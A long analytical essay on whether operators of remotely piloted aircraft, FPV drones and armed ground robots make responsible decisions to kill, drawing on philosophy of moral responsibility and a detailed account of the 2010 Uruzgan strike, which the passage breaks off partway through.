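# Control and Awareness in Remote Killing: Do Operators of Teleoperated Military Robots Make Deliberate, Responsible Decisions?

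## How does a soldier fight through a remotely controlled robot?

In teleoperation, a person controls a machine from a distance, seeing through its sensors and sending it commands. Its military use goes back at least to July 1917, when the French captain Max Boucher flew an aircraft by radio for about a thousand metres, according to *Not so remote drone warfare* (Jeangène Vilmer, 2021), a study of French drone crews. Live video and satellite links later made teleoperation an ordinary way of killing. The Royal Air Force (RAF) introduced the Reaper, a large drone that can carry missiles, in 2007 for the war in Afghanistan, and Russia and Ukraine now fight each other largely with drones.

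An operator is anyone who steers the machine or aims or releases its weapon, so a crew can have several operators. What operators see, and how long they have to think about it, depends a great deal on whether the machine is a large remotely piloted aircraft, a small "first-person view" (FPV) drone or an armed ground robot.

### Remotely piloted aircraft

The best-known armed aircraft of this kind is the American MQ-9 Reaper, which can stay in the air for about 27 hours and carries missiles and laser-guided bombs. A pilot flies it and commands the mission. A sensor operator beside the pilot handles the cameras and the laser that guides the weapons. Clausen, in *Piecing the puzzle together, RPAs provide crucial CAP capabilities*, also counts a mission intelligence coordinator as part of the crew. According to the U.S. Air Force fact sheet *MQ-9 Reaper* (2026), the crew normally works from the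 continental United States, while the aircraft flies over another continent.

Commands and video travel by satellite, which causes a delay. CorpWatch's *Drone, Inc* puts it at about a second between the United States and a drone over Yemen. If the video takes as long to return, a command reaches the aircraft some two seconds after the scene that prompted it. In that time, a motorcycle travelling at 50 kilometres an hour covers about 28 metres. Because of the delay, a separate crew near the runway handles take-off and landing using a direct antenna. A lag in those phases "could be detrimental to the aircraft", one sensor operator explained in an article on MilitarySpot. The delay may be shrinking, as the U.S. National Guard has tested a satellite upgrade that it says cuts the Reaper's delay by a factor of ten.

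A large organisation supports the two operators. Jeangène Vilmer cites a figure of 210 people, including analysts and lawyers, to keep a group of four American Reapers working around the clock. France puts the pilot, sensor operator, intelligence officer and image interpreter in one cockpit, while in the American system these four may sit in three different places. French officers chose to keep them together because they thought that people who are separated attend only to their own part of the task and make mistakes. They also chose to station their crews in the theatre of war, so the technology does not require crews to fight from another continent, as those of some air forces do.

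*Cleared hot*, James Thompson's article for the U.S. Air Force, explains how an American crew gets from watching to killing. Planners vet some targets in advance, but most strikes by the wing Thompson describes are "dynamic", meaning that the target turns up during the flight.

The crew first watches a place or a person, often for hours, to establish who is there and whether they are hostile. Peter Lee, who interviewed members of Britain's Reaper squadrons, reports in *The Distance Paradox* that crews can watch for days, weeks or even months before a strike on a particular wanted individual. The pilot then judges that the target is valid and reports this to the joint terminal attack controller, who directs air strikes for the troops on the ground.

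That report starts a request for permission to attack, which people outside the cockpit decide. The controller takes the request to the ground force commander. A targeting specialist estimates the likely harm to civilians, a military lawyer checks the legal requirements, and the commander then seeks approval from the first one-star general up the chain of command. This can take a few minutes or several hours. If the general approves, the controller reads the pilot a "nine-line", a standard message that sets out the attack, and the pilot briefs the sensor operator on how they will carry it out.

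Firing a missile takes little time. Lee (2019), in slides also titled *The Distance Paradox*, quotes what was said during one British strike. Someone asks the crew to confirm that all are "happy", and three people answer. The controller says "Cleared hot". The pilot counts down from three, says "Rifle", the call for a missile launch, and squeezes the trigger. The sensor operator then aims the missile by holding the laser on the target until the missile arrives. Lee told Forces News that he watched a strike on an Islamic State fighter who had roughly 30 seconds to live once the missile was in the air.

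Those seconds matter because the crew can still make the missile miss. Thompson describes two ways to stop a strike. Before launch, the controller can call an abort, and the pilot holds fire. After launch, the controller can order the sensor operator to move the laser to empty ground, and the missile follows it. A crew can also decide not to fire after being cleared to. The Conversation describes an RAF crew in Afghanistan that called off a strike because the sensor operator thought he had glimpsed a second person at the edge of the picture. The pilot had seen nothing, and the rules allowed the shot.

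After a strike, the aircraft usually stays overhead, and the same crew checks the result by looking closely at the bodies and counting them. Fast-jet pilots seldom have to do this because they are already on their way home.

### FPV drones

An FPV drone is a four-propeller machine seven to twelve inches across, with a forward-facing camera and an explosive charge of up to 1.5 kilograms. The pilot wears goggles that show the camera's picture and usually flies the drone straight into the target, which destroys both. Mykhailo Fedorov, Ukraine's former defence minister, said that drones of all types account for 95% of battlefield strikes (Thomas, 2026, *Drones accounting for over 95% of strikes*). Ukraine counted 302,000 Russian casualties from attack drones between January and late October (ArmyInform, 2026, *Russian Losses From Ukrainian Drone Strikes Exceed 300,000 personnel this year*). Russia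 reportedly used 8,836 one-way attack drones in a single day in early December, and more than 10,000 on one day in October (Katola, 2026, *Russia uses 8,836 kamikaze drones against Ukraine in 24 hours*). These figures come from Ukraine and do not count FPV drones separately, but even if they are heavily inflated, there are still thousands of drone attacks a day.

Jajcay (2025), a former Slovak officer who served on a Ukrainian FPV team in the Donbas for six months in 2024 and 2025, gives the clearest account of a typical sortie. *I Fought in Ukraine and Here’s Why FPV Drones Kind of Suck* puts the time from request to impact at about 15 minutes in the best conditions.

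A sortie begins with a request from higher command, which has already found the target. The team can refuse on practical grounds, such as bad weather or jamming. Jajcay mentions no further clearance once the drone is in the air, so the request in effect includes permission to strike. After accepting it, the team prepares a drone (a quarter are faulty) and may have to wait up to half an hour for a free radio frequency.

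In flight, the pilot steers by a poor video picture and a navigator's spoken directions. The drone has no compass or satellite navigation, so the navigator talks the pilot towards the target, which may be up to ten kilometres from the team. The navigator can usually see both the pilot's video and the pictures from reconnaissance drones. The pilot has to recognise the target on arrival, and only then judges whether it is the right thing to hit. There is little time to do this because an FPV drone cannot really hover, fly slowly or linger. To attack, the pilot just keeps steering towards the target until the video stops.

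The pilot sometimes loses the video before the drone hits, because hills and buildings block the radio signal near the ground. A pilot may therefore climb, point the drone at the target and let momentum carry it there. Nobody can call off the attack after that. Enemy jamming brought down the drone in 31% of the team's sorties. In 43%, the drone hit its intended target and the warhead worked. Another weapon, often a mortar, had already struck most of those targets.

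The explosion destroys the pilot's own camera, so other people largely have to check the result. Mukhina (2026) reported in *Ukraine's drone pilots hit 76.5% more Russian infantry than two months ago* that Ukraine's drone forces count only losses they can verify in the military's Delta system.

Some newer drones trail a fibre-optic cable instead of using radio, so jammers cannot disrupt them. A pilot can land one beside a road and wait several hours for a vehicle to pass, which gives the pilot some of the time to watch that a Reaper crew has. However, the cable can snag, and the drone cannot easily circle. Skill is another limit. In *Of fiber-optics and FPVs* (Gosselin-Malo, 2025), a Ukrainian trainer says it takes at least three months to bring a newcomer to beginner level, but most of the pilots Jajcay met had learned on the job.

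### Armed ground robots

The U.S. Army sent a few machine-gun robots called SWORDS to Iraq in 2007, but ground robots remained rare until the war in Ukraine. UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine's Ground Robots Just Passed 25,000 Missions a Month* reports that Ukrainian robots carried out more than 25,000 missions in August 2026, including supply runs and evacuations as well as combat.

In 2025 a Ukrainian unit held a position for 45 days using one robot armed with a machine gun. Its commander, Mykola Zinkevych, described the operation to Tucha (2026) in *How "Makar" is building the NC13 ground strike drone unit*. In a later assault the unit used robots to take prisoners. It also drives explosive-laden robots into dugouts, where two robots do a job that would otherwise need up to eight soldiers. The unit claims 6,000 "lives saved" by counting the soldiers it did not have to send, rather than the deaths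 it prevented.

Larger attacks are less certain to work. *Ukraine just sent 28 armed robots at Russian lines with zero soldiers* (Axe, November 2026) reported that Russian drones had stopped the robots. Defense Express' *russian Sources Report Large-Scale Ukrainian Ground Robotic Assault Near Lyman*, citing Russian sources, lists grenade launchers and anti-tank weapons among the robots' weapons.

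| | Remotely piloted aircraft | FPV drone | Armed ground robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance from target | Often thousands of kilometres; less for crews in the theatre | Up to about 10 km | Behind the position that the robot holds or attacks |
| Danger to operator | Almost none at a home base | Real: the team works near the front | Less than for the infantry it replaces |
| Length of observation | Hours; sometimes weeks or months | Minutes; hours if a fibre-optic drone lies in wait | Minutes in an assault; up to 45 days in defence |
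| Time at the end | Roughly 30 seconds of missile flight in one strike | Seconds, with no hovering | Varies: a gunner can wait, unless the enemy is close |
| People involved | Crew of two to four; commander, lawyer and analysts behind them | Pilot and navigator; reconnaissance teams and command behind them | Robot team and its workshop; often drone crews overhead |
| Can it be called off? | Yes, even after launch with a laser-guided missile | Yes, until the pilot commits or loses the link | Yes, until the gun fires or the charge explodes, if the link holds |

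### What the law and the orders require

The law of war has no special category for an attacker who is far away. The International Committee of the Red Cross's *Frequently Asked Questions* on drones applies the law's duties equally to operators and their chain of command.

Distinction means an attacker may aim only at fighters and military objects, and not at anyone who is clearly surrendering. Proportionality forbids attacking a lawful target if the expected harm to nearby civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage. It does not forbid every civilian death. Precautions are the practical steps an attacker must take, wherever feasible, to avoid or reduce harm to civilians.

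Two British strikes, as described by the Ministry of Defence, illustrate the last two duties. In May 2017 a Reaper crew watched Islamic State fighters gather a crowd in the Syrian town of Abu Kamal for a public execution. The crew could not fire at the executioners because too many civilians stood around them, so it hit a sentry on a nearby roof, and the fighters fled, according to the statement in Airwars' *UK MoD for May 9, 2017* (2017). In June 2025 another crew followed a man on a motorcycle in north-western Syria and waited to fire until no civilians were around, UK Defence Journal reported. An FPV pilot can rarely do either, and the ICRC warns that low-resolution cameras often make it hard to tell a lawful target from an unlawful one or to see who else might be hurt.

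Rules of engagement are a military's own orders about whom its forces may attack, with what and when. They may be stricter than the law but never looser. They can differ between allies who fly the same aircraft, as they did for American and British Reaper crews, according to Drone Wars UK's *Watching, Killing* (2017), an account of a talk by Lee. The rules allow attacks but don't require them, so the crew in Afghanistan could call off a strike that its rules permitted.

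In debates about such weapons, a human is said to be "in the loop" when the machine cannot act until that person does something, and "on the loop" when the machine acts by itself while a person supervises and can step in. Jeangène Vilmer points out that some large drones can take off, land and even run a surveillance flight with the crew on the loop, but the crew remains in the loop for choosing a target and deciding to fire. Ground robots are starting to divide the work in a similar way. Militarnyi's *Achilles Fighters Test AI KIT in Combat* (2026) describes a combat trial of software that handles navigation.

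The Australian Army Research Centre describes decisions about lethal action as still "human-centred". Humans do make these decisions, but it is not obvious which human does, or whether the operator who pulls the trigger is really deciding. Before a Reaper pilot fires, a commander has weighed the harm to civilians and a general has approved the strike. The pilot of a first-person-view (FPV) drone works with fewer people, has far less time, and flies at a target that somebody else picked. In 2010 the Dutch researchers Lambèr Royakkers and Rinie van Est argued that remote operators, whom they called "cubicle warriors", were losing the control and awareness they need to be held responsible for their actions.

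## When is a decision to kill deliberate enough to answer for?

Whether Royakkers and van Est were right depends on how much control and awareness a person needs in order to be responsible for a killing. Philosophers usually set two conditions. The control condition requires that the person be able to guide the action by reasons. The knowledge condition requires that the person know, or ought to know, what the action is and what it will do. Someone who fails either condition has an excuse, even if the result is terrible.

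### Control

Royakkers and van Est took their idea of control from the American philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, who call it guidance control. According to Fischer (2006), in *The Free Will Revolution (Continued)*, guidance control requires that the action come from a mechanism that is the agent's own and is "moderately" responsive to reasons.

A mechanism here is the process that leads to an action, such as weighing evidence, following a habit or giving in to a phobia. It responds to reasons if, in a good range of circumstances, a strong reason to act differently would lead the person to do so. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, give the example of an agoraphobic who knows it would be right to rescue someone in the street, and would be safe doing so, but cannot go outside. The phobia does not respond to that reason,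 so the agoraphobic has an excuse. The British crew that called off a strike because a second person might have been present acted from a mechanism that does respond to reasons.

In *Moral Responsibility for Actions*, a chapter first published in 1998, Fischer and Ravizza (2012) began by requiring a mechanism that is "weakly" responsive to reasons, then revised this to a moderately responsive one. The moderate standard is stricter about recognising reasons than about acting on them. A pilot who would hold fire for three children but not for four is not really recognising the reason. But if a pilot understands why the shot is wrong and takes it anyway, he or she can still be responsible, and is often the clearest case for blame.

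The mechanism also has to be the agent's own. Fischer thinks people make it their own gradually, as they grow up and learn that their choices have effects and that others may fairly praise or resent them for those choices. Brainwashing fails this requirement because the resulting behaviour follows somebody else's reasons. A person who hands a decision to a device can still meet it, since, as Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven point out, someone who knowingly settles an important matter by tossing a coin cannot shift the blame to the coin.

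Guidance control does not require the ability to do otherwise, which Fischer treats as a separate kind of control. Suppose a pilot weighs the evidence and fires, while a supervisor stands ready to take over and fire if the pilot refuses. The target would have died either way, but the shot came from the pilot's own judgement, which is enough for guidance control. This makes the concept useful in a military setting, where a pilot who refuses can often expect someone else to take the shot.

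However, a mechanism that generally responds to reasons can still miss a crucial one if nothing on the screen reveals it. Whether the pilot is to blame then depends on the knowledge condition.

### Knowledge, and ignorance that does not excuse

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018) gives the example of John, who presses a button that starts the treadmill Mary is standing on. She falls and breaks her arm. For John to be blameworthy, he plausibly has to be aware that he is starting a treadmill rather than switching on a light, that someone may get hurt, and that this makes the action wrong. Some philosophers add that he must believe he could do something else instead. For a drone operator, this would mean knowing that the trigger will send a missile at this particular man, that he is a farmer, that the blast will reach the house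 behind him, and perhaps that the crew could wait.

Ignorance of such facts is often a good excuse. In *When Ignorance is No Excuse*, Alvarez and Littlejohn give the example of a person who puts sugar in someone's tea without knowing that it contains arsenic. But the excuse fails if the person is to blame for the ignorance, as Rudy also says when introducing the problem in *A capacitarian account of culpable ignorance*. John, for example, may have thrown away the instructions without reading them. Holly Smith calls this a "benighting act", an earlier act or omission that leaves a person ignorant later. John is then to blame for the broken arm because he is to blame for throwing away the instructions, much as a drunk driver is to blame for a crash because of the decision to drink. An operator's benighting act might be skipping a briefing or ignoring a colleague's doubts about the target.

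If John did not realise that he ought to read the instructions, some philosophers, known as volitionists, would blame him only if that ignorance traces back to a moment when he knowingly did wrong. Since such moments are rare, or at least hard to find, hardly anyone would be to blame for what they do in ignorance. *Ethics of ignorance* (Wieland, 2020) contrasts this with attributionism, on which people are to blame for any ignorance that comes from a lack of moral concern. William FitzPatrick, whose view the Stanford Encyclopedia also describes, thinks people are to blame for ignorance that comes from laziness or arrogance if they could reasonably have been expected to find out. Neil Levy objects that an arrogant man sees no reason to check his views, so it isn't reasonable to expect him to.

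Levy's objection is weaker when applied to trained soldiers than to most people. Armed forces teach operators to verify targets, and the law of war requires feasible precautions. An operator might not know who is on the screen, but can rarely claim not to have known about the duty to check.

### The "cubicle warrior" argument

Royakkers and van Est's main argument has five steps:

1. People are responsible for a decision only if they make it voluntarily and knowingly.
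2. Operators who fight through a screen, in safety and with controls like those of a computer game, come to see their targets as less than human.
3. Dehumanising a victim is a form of moral disengagement, so it switches off the guilt that would otherwise hold the operator back.
4. A disengaged operator does not reflect properly on a decision and is therefore not fully aware of its consequences.
5. The knowledge condition requires full awareness of the consequences, so the operator does not meet it.

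In 2010 operators still assigned the robot's tasks and checked how it carried them out, but Royakkers and van Est expected the job to shift towards monitoring, in which the operator watches and steps in only if something goes wrong. They linked this shift to "locus of control", a psychological term for how far people believe they control outcomes. People who believe they have little control are more likely to go along with harmful decisions, according to research they cited. Monitoring would therefore increase moral disengagement, and it would also leave the operator less to decide. They forecast that altered images of the battlefield, ethical rules built into the machines and faster decisions would push operators towards monitoring.

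Royakkers and van Est concluded that nobody can "reasonably" hold such operators responsible, even though people can do so "in general". They seem to mean that the person who fired would still be the obvious one to blame, but that blaming them would be unfair. For blame to be fair, operators would need real control, which Royakkers and van Est thought depended on "a vivid awareness of what is at stake".

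Royakkers later put the point more cautiously, writing with Olsthoorn in *Lethal Military Robots* (2018) that operators have "partly lost control" and that the criteria for responsibility "might not always be met". This claim is easier to defend but much weaker, since it could be true even if most operators are responsible for most strikes.

The original argument has a problem whether or not screens dehumanise, which is a question for evidence about operators. Royakkers and van Est first say that the knowledge condition covers what people should know or can reasonably be expected to know. By the fifth step, they require operators to be *fully aware* of the consequences, which is a different standard. An operator who has stopped thinking about the people on the screen may lack full awareness but still be able to think about them. To reach their conclusion, Royakkers and van Est also need to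 show that a disengaged operator could not reasonably be expected to do better.

Royakkers and Olsthoorn report a similar objection from the philosopher Alex Leveringhaus. Leveringhaus argues that operators who lack moral awareness still have a duty to take adequate steps to get the relevant facts, and may still be negligent if they rely on a technology that puts innocent people at risk.

### Does responsibility require feeling?

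Royakkers and van Est describe a "horror scenario" in which an operator kills people while believing he is playing a computer game. Unless he should have seen through the deception, his ignorance would excuse him completely. But the pilots who flew over Iraq and Afghanistan knew they were at war, so even if some of them felt nothing, they were not ignorant in the same sense.

Philosophers distinguish background beliefs from "occurrent" beliefs, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Conditions of Moral Responsibility* describes as "consciously thought, considered, or felt". If responsibility required occurrent beliefs at the time of acting, people could escape blame by choosing not to think about what they were doing. A babysitter who forgot about a child's allergy would also have an excuse, which seems wrong to many philosophers.

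Michael Zimmerman, a volitionist, replies that a belief a person isn't thinking about at the time cannot be part of their reason for acting, and so cannot make the act a knowing wrong. But background beliefs do seem to be part of people's reasons. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, a person decides to go to the park because they need a break from work. They also go because the park is pleasant and their friends are often there, though neither thought crosses their mind. In the same way, an operator can act on the knowledge that a missile kills people without dwelling on it.

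Royakkers and van Est could give a better answer. An operator may be able to state that a man is about to die without that fact having any influence on the decision. This operator knows the facts but can't respond to them, so the problem is one of control. On this reading, vivid awareness is knowledge that can still change the decision, and it makes sense that Royakkers and van Est thought control depended on it.

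This version of the argument is more plausible but harder to prove. The evidence would have to show that disengaged operators keep firing when they have a strong reason to stop. A pilot who shrugged after a killing would not be enough, because a surgeon can be calm about cutting into a patient and still stop at once when something goes wrong. Royakkers and van Est hoped for displays that would convey the moral reality of a strike while reducing the strong emotions that can lead to war crimes, so they did not want operators to feel as much as possible either.

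### If a screen excuses, does hatred?

An infantryman who thinks of the enemy as vermin and shoots a prisoner has dehumanised his victim at least as thoroughly as a bored drone pilot has. If dehumanising a victim defeats the knowledge condition, then the infantryman also has an excuse, as do many of the people who carry out massacres, and few would accept that conclusion.

According to the Perpetrator Studies Network (2018), Matthew Talbert and Jessica Wolfendale argue in their book on war crimes that blame can rest on the attitude an action shows towards the victim, so perpetrators who honestly think they are doing right can still be to blame. In *War Crimes*, a review written at the U.S. military academy at West Point, Woodside explains how this fits with the ordinary excuse of ignorance. Someone who unknowingly serves a friend poisonous food shows no ill will. A torturer who thinks torture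 is permissible knows that he is hurting somebody, and his mistake about whether that is wrong may show contempt for the victim. Ignorance of the circumstances can therefore excuse someone in a way that moral ignorance cannot. On this view, dehumanising the target is part of what an operator would be to blame for.

Royakkers and van Est could reply that the infantryman's hatred is his own, whereas the armed forces built the screen that made the operator indifferent. Fischer and Ravizza's ownership requirement gives this reply some support, since manipulated people do not act from a mechanism of their own. But armies also shape infantrymen through training and propaganda, and Talbert and Wolfendale hold that it does not matter how perpetrators acquired their attitudes.

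Their view is open to dispute. Woodside thinks they sometimes assume what they need to prove, that soldiers under heavy pressure retain enough agency to be to blame. He identifies a weaker view, on which blameless moral ignorance reduces blame without removing it. John Doris and Dominic Murphy go further, arguing that soldiers, including those who abused prisoners at Abu Ghraib in Iraq, often have an excuse because their situation impairs their moral judgement. *Situationism, normative competence, and responsibility for wartime behavior* disputes this. Whichever view is right, it applies to infantrymen as much as to operators. Remoteness makes a difference of its own only if the equipment hides facts that a soldier on the spot would have seen.

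Royakkers and van Est relied on the psychologist Albert Bandura's theory of moral disengagement. *Disengaging morality from robotic war* (Bandura, 2017) describes disengagement as something people do to live with harming others, for example by passing responsibility up the chain of command. Bandura did not present it as an excuse. He also thought it was selective. He wrote that drone pilots were not distraught about killing combatants when they felt justified, but that close-up video of dead women and children haunted them. *Moral disengagement revisited* (Bandura, 2017), a reply to Peter Lee, adds that people at war can be morally engaged in a mission while disengaging from the killing it involves. If disengagement is this selective, operators can still recognise a reason not to kill, and they meet at least that part of the control condition.

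### Feeling powerless and being powerless

Locus of control concerns what people *believe* about their influence. A sensor operator who feels they have little influence may still be able to save someone's life by moving the laser to empty ground, while another may feel fully in charge while approving whatever the software recommends. Royakkers and van Est infer from operators' lower sense of control that they lack control, as though belief and fact always matched.

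Fischer calls guidance control "subjective" because people have it only if they see themselves as agents whose choices affect the world. Picek (2014) makes a related point about armed drones in *Technology, Ethical Responsibility, and Blameworthiness in Just War Theory*, arguing that people who do not believe their actions can affect an outcome cannot make a moral decision about it. So an operator who honestly and reasonably believed that the trigger was disconnected would not be responsible for what happened when he pressed it.

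But this covers few real operators. Fischer means a general belief that nearly every adult has, and an operator who says "it's not my call" still has it. The belief also has to rest on the evidence, and an operator who is allowed to refuse, and whose colleagues sometimes do, has poor grounds for feeling powerless. A low sense of control may make operators more likely to go along with a bad strike, which is a good reason to change their working conditions, but it doesn't show that they had no choice.

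### Is responsibility all or nothing?

Control and knowledge both come in degrees, though Royakkers and van Est write as if operators either are responsible or are not. For Picek, people are less to blame when they have less control. Blame for acting in ignorance ranges from full, if someone was grossly negligent or avoided finding out, to none, if others deliberately deceived them or there was critically little time. Difficulty may also reduce blame. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* cites Gunnar Björnsson's argument that a slaveholder in the ancient world is less to blame than one today, because it was harder in that society to show proper moral concern. By the same reasoning, if it is harder to care about people through a screen, an operator who fails to do so may deserve less blame, though still some.

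Picek also argues that involving more people in a strike can increase the number who are to blame without reducing how much each is to blame. If an intelligence analyst is partly to blame, for example, that does not by itself make the commander less so. The involvement of many others therefore does not show that the operator bears little responsibility.

In defence of Royakkers and van Est, there has to be a cutoff somewhere, because anyone deciding whether to punish an operator needs a yes or a no. Fischer and Ravizza's "moderate" responsiveness is itself a threshold. But if there is a threshold, it matters how far an operator has disengaged. An operator who is somewhat numb after a year of strikes is probably still well above it.

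### Tracking and tracing

Guidance control was a theory of individuals, but an operator decides with the help of cameras, software and other people. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven therefore extended it to whole systems. Although they were writing mainly about autonomous weapons, their point that a human "in the loop" is not enough also applies to teleoperated ones. A person who presses a button by reflex whenever a light comes on is in the loop but controls very little. For Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, a system is under *meaningful* human control only if it meets two conditions, which they call tracking and tracing.

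Tracking means that what the system does would change if the relevant facts or human reasons changed. The idea is adapted from Robert Nozick's view that a person knows something only if their belief would change if the truth did. Suppose a crew uses a camera to check whether there are children at a target. The camera tracks this fact if the crew would believe there were children when there were, and would not believe it when there were none. The weapon must also not fire if children are there.

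A system can give the right answers and still fail to track the relevant reasons. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe software that learned to tell photographs of wolves from those of huskies by detecting snow in the background, so it would have labeled a husky in the snow a wolf. A video feed can cause the same failure. If a spade and a rifle look identical at the available resolution, a crew that fires at "a man with a rifle" is responding to a long, thin shape.

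Tracking can also stop partway through an attack. If a child runs into view, a Reaper crew can respond as long as it can still steer its missile away. If an FPV pilot loses the video in the final dive, the drone will hit whatever is there. The attack can still be partly under human control if the pilot chose a place and a moment in which a child was very unlikely to appear, but the tracking then depends on how well the pilot judged the situation beforehand.

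Tracing requires that an outcome lead back to at least one person who understands both what the system can do and that others may rightly hold them to account for the outcome. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe a gap that opens when programmers know a weapon's limits but think its use is the commanders' business, while the commanders accept responsibility but overestimate the weapon. In a teleoperated strike, the sensor operator may know how poor the picture is but think that the general who approved the strike is answerable for it. The general may accept this but believe the picture was good. In that case neither meets the tracing condition, even though both were in the loop.

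If an operator could not meet the conditions for responsibility, through no fault of their own, responsibility may pass to others, such as the people who designed or supplied the equipment. But Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven think that operators have a duty to check whether a system will let them do what they ought to do, and that designers have a duty to make that check possible.

Meaningful human control ensures only that a strike follows somebody's reasons and that this person can answer for it. Neither condition makes a weapon morally good, since a commander who deliberately uses a drone to kill civilians may have complete control over it.

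### One mistaken strike, three operators

Suppose an operator watching a road at dusk through a drone's camera sees a farmer clearing a blocked drain with a metal rod, mistakes him for a fighter burying a bomb, and kills him. Consider three different operators who might have fired.

The *misled* operator watches for as long as the rules require. The display labels the man a confirmed fighter, but the label comes from another man's phone, and nothing on the screen reveals the error. The *careless* operator sees no such label. There is plenty of fuel, no troops are in danger, and zooming in would show the drain, but the operator doesn't bother. The *ordered* operator receives coordinates and an instruction to fire, with no usable picture and no other way to check. The commander says another crew has confirmed the target.

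| Operator | Royakkers and van Est | Guidance control and culpable ignorance | Talbert and Wolfendale | Tracking and tracing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misled | Not responsible, because the operator could not check the information | In control, but blamelessly ignorant, so not to blame | Not to blame, because a factual mistake shows no ill will | Tracking failed; responsibility passes to someone behind the display, if anyone there understood its limits |
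| Careless | Unclear: disengagement may excuse, but the operator should have known | To blame for not looking, and so for the death | To blame if the carelessness shows too little concern for the man | The equipment could track the facts, but the operator did not use it; the death traces to the operator |
| Ordered | Not responsible if the operator had no real control | Depends on whether the operator could refuse and had good reason to trust the order | Depends on whether the operator trusted the commander or simply did not care | The death traces to the commander, if the commander understood what the operator could not see |

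The case of the misled operator most strongly supports Royakkers and van Est's view, and the other accounts lead to the same conclusion about it. That agreement would weaken if the operator knew that such labels were often wrong, because relying on one without asking where it came from would then be a fault.

The careless operator is the hardest case for them. If boredom and distance caused the carelessness, their argument from disengagement suggests that the operator should be excused, despite having had more time and better information than most soldiers ever get. Their own rule about what people should know suggests that the operator is still responsible, and I think most readers would follow the rule. Only a strict volitionist would hesitate, and would want to know whether it ever occurred to the operator that a longer look was necessary.

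According to Picek, when a soldier unknowingly kills civilians on the unjust orders of a commander who knows better, the blame falls on the commander, but if the soldier also knows that the orders are unjust, it falls on both. An operator under orders who knows only that there is no way to check is between these cases. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports Alexander Guerrero's argument that people who are unsure whether an act is permissible can be to blame for going ahead, because uncertainty about serious harm is a reason for restraint. So the operator needs good grounds for trusting the order. A procedure in which another crew watches the target and a lawyer reviews the strike could provide them, but rank alone could not. If the commander backed the order with a serious threat, the operator might have the separate excuse of coercion.

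### What a deliberate remote decision requires

The careless operator also shows that Royakkers and van Est were wrong to treat a deliberate decision and a responsible one as the same thing. That operator did not deliberate properly and is to blame for exactly that reason. Making operators answerable is therefore a lower standard than making sure that they decide well. For a remote decision to kill to be deliberate:

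- The operator must know who the target is, why attacking is justified and who else may be hurt, or have good reason to trust the people who established this.
- The operator must understand what the display cannot show, and be able to look longer or ask questions when this matters.
- The knowledge that people will die must be able to change the decision, whether or not the operator feels anything.
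- The operator must have a real opportunity to refuse or stop the attack while stopping it would still make a difference.
- At least one person must both understand the weapon's limits and accept that they will have to answer for the result.

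## How much can operators know about the people they see?

To decide properly whether to kill someone, an operator has to know who is on the screen and what that person is doing. Researchers call this situation awareness, and the engineer Mica Endsley divided it into three levels: perceiving what is in a scene, understanding what it means, and anticipating what will happen next. An operator watching the farmer at the blocked drain would have to see the rod and the drain, understand that he was clearing a blockage, and expect him to go home afterwards.

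Remote operators perceive only what the sensors pick up and the link carries. A camera zoomed in on a man's hands shows little of the road around him, and zooming out makes his hands hard to see. In the National Research Council's *Interfaces for Ground and Air Military Robots* (2005), workshop speakers warned that ground robots need more detailed pictures than aircraft do, but that bandwidth restricted what they could send. If the signal drops out, the operator misses what happens in the meantime and may then follow the wrong car.

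Drone video is also normally silent, and a drone cannot transmit smells. A soldier at a checkpoint might hear children in the back of a car or smell petrol, and can ask the driver where he is going.

Operators can misunderstand what they see even when the picture is good, because harmless and hostile behaviour often look the same from above. People who travel together at night may be gathering to attack or keeping each other safe. Operators then predict what the group will do based on which explanation they believe. Expectations can also distort perception, since an operator who already expects an attack is more likely to see a rifle in a blurred shape.

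### Uruzgan, 21 February 2010

At three in the morning, a U.S. Special Forces team and 30 Afghan soldiers and police landed near Khod, a village in Uruzgan province, Afghanistan, to look for a bomb factory. According to *The Compliance Trap and the Protection of Civilians* (Holder, 2021), the village was deserted, and intercepted radio calls told Taliban fighters to prepare an attack. A few miles to the north, the crew of an American gunship had spotted vehicles driving towards Khod. The passengers were Hazaras, an ethnic group the Taliban had persecuted, and they were travelling together in the dark for safety.

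The gunship was running out of fuel, so a crew in Nevada took over the watch with a Predator, an older armed drone. Analysts in Florida, led by a civilian contractor according to the Los Angeles Times (2011), saw the same video. They could send typed messages to the drone crew but could not speak to the troops.

Geographical Imaginations' *Under Afghan Skies (3)*, by the geographer Derek Gregory, uses the army's investigation file to reconstruct what followed. At 05:34 the pilot and sensor operator thought they saw a man with a rifle, and the analysts agreed it was possible. Two minutes later the analysts reported a child, and at 05:38 two children. The sensor operator doubted that children would be out at that hour. The pilot complained that the analysts were quick to call children but not rifles. He then told the controller with the troops about "two possible children". The analysts' messages,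 as an intelligence NCO later read them to investigators, did not contain the word "possible", though the NCO maintained that every call before the strike was only a possibility.

At about 07:30 the pilot passed on the analysts' count of 21 "military-age males", no females and two possible children. The controller asked whether the children were teenagers or toddlers. Without consulting the analysts, the crew answered that they were in their early teens. The analysts agreed, then changed the two possible children in their count to one adolescent. The controller replied that a 12- or 13-year-old with a weapon was just as dangerous.

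Everyone who relied on that count was misinformed. The vehicles carried more than 30 civilians, according to U.S. Forces-Afghanistan's *U.S. releases Uruzgan investigation findings* (2010). One of the women later remembered getting out with the men to pray at a stop the crew had watched.

The crew also treated missing evidence as a sign of guilt. When the infrared camera showed cold spots on the passengers' chests, the pilot said that men in the area hid weapons under their clothes. When the passengers got out without rifles, the crew supposed that the rifles were still in the vehicles. If both seeing a rifle and not seeing one support the same belief, looking for rifles cannot test it. The crew even took the dawn prayer as a sign that the passengers were Taliban.

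Shortly before seven, two fighter jets flew over and the vehicles turned west, away from Khod. The analysts wrote that the convoy seemed to be leaving the area, then that it was too far from the troops to be "flanking" them (moving round to attack from the side). The drone crew's intelligence coordinator answered that it was too soon to tell, and nobody passed the analysts' view to the troops. The pilot later defended reading the movement as flanking, calling it "conservative" because it protected the soldiers. When investigators asked the controller what the convoy could have done to avoid the strike, he said it could have "travelled north".

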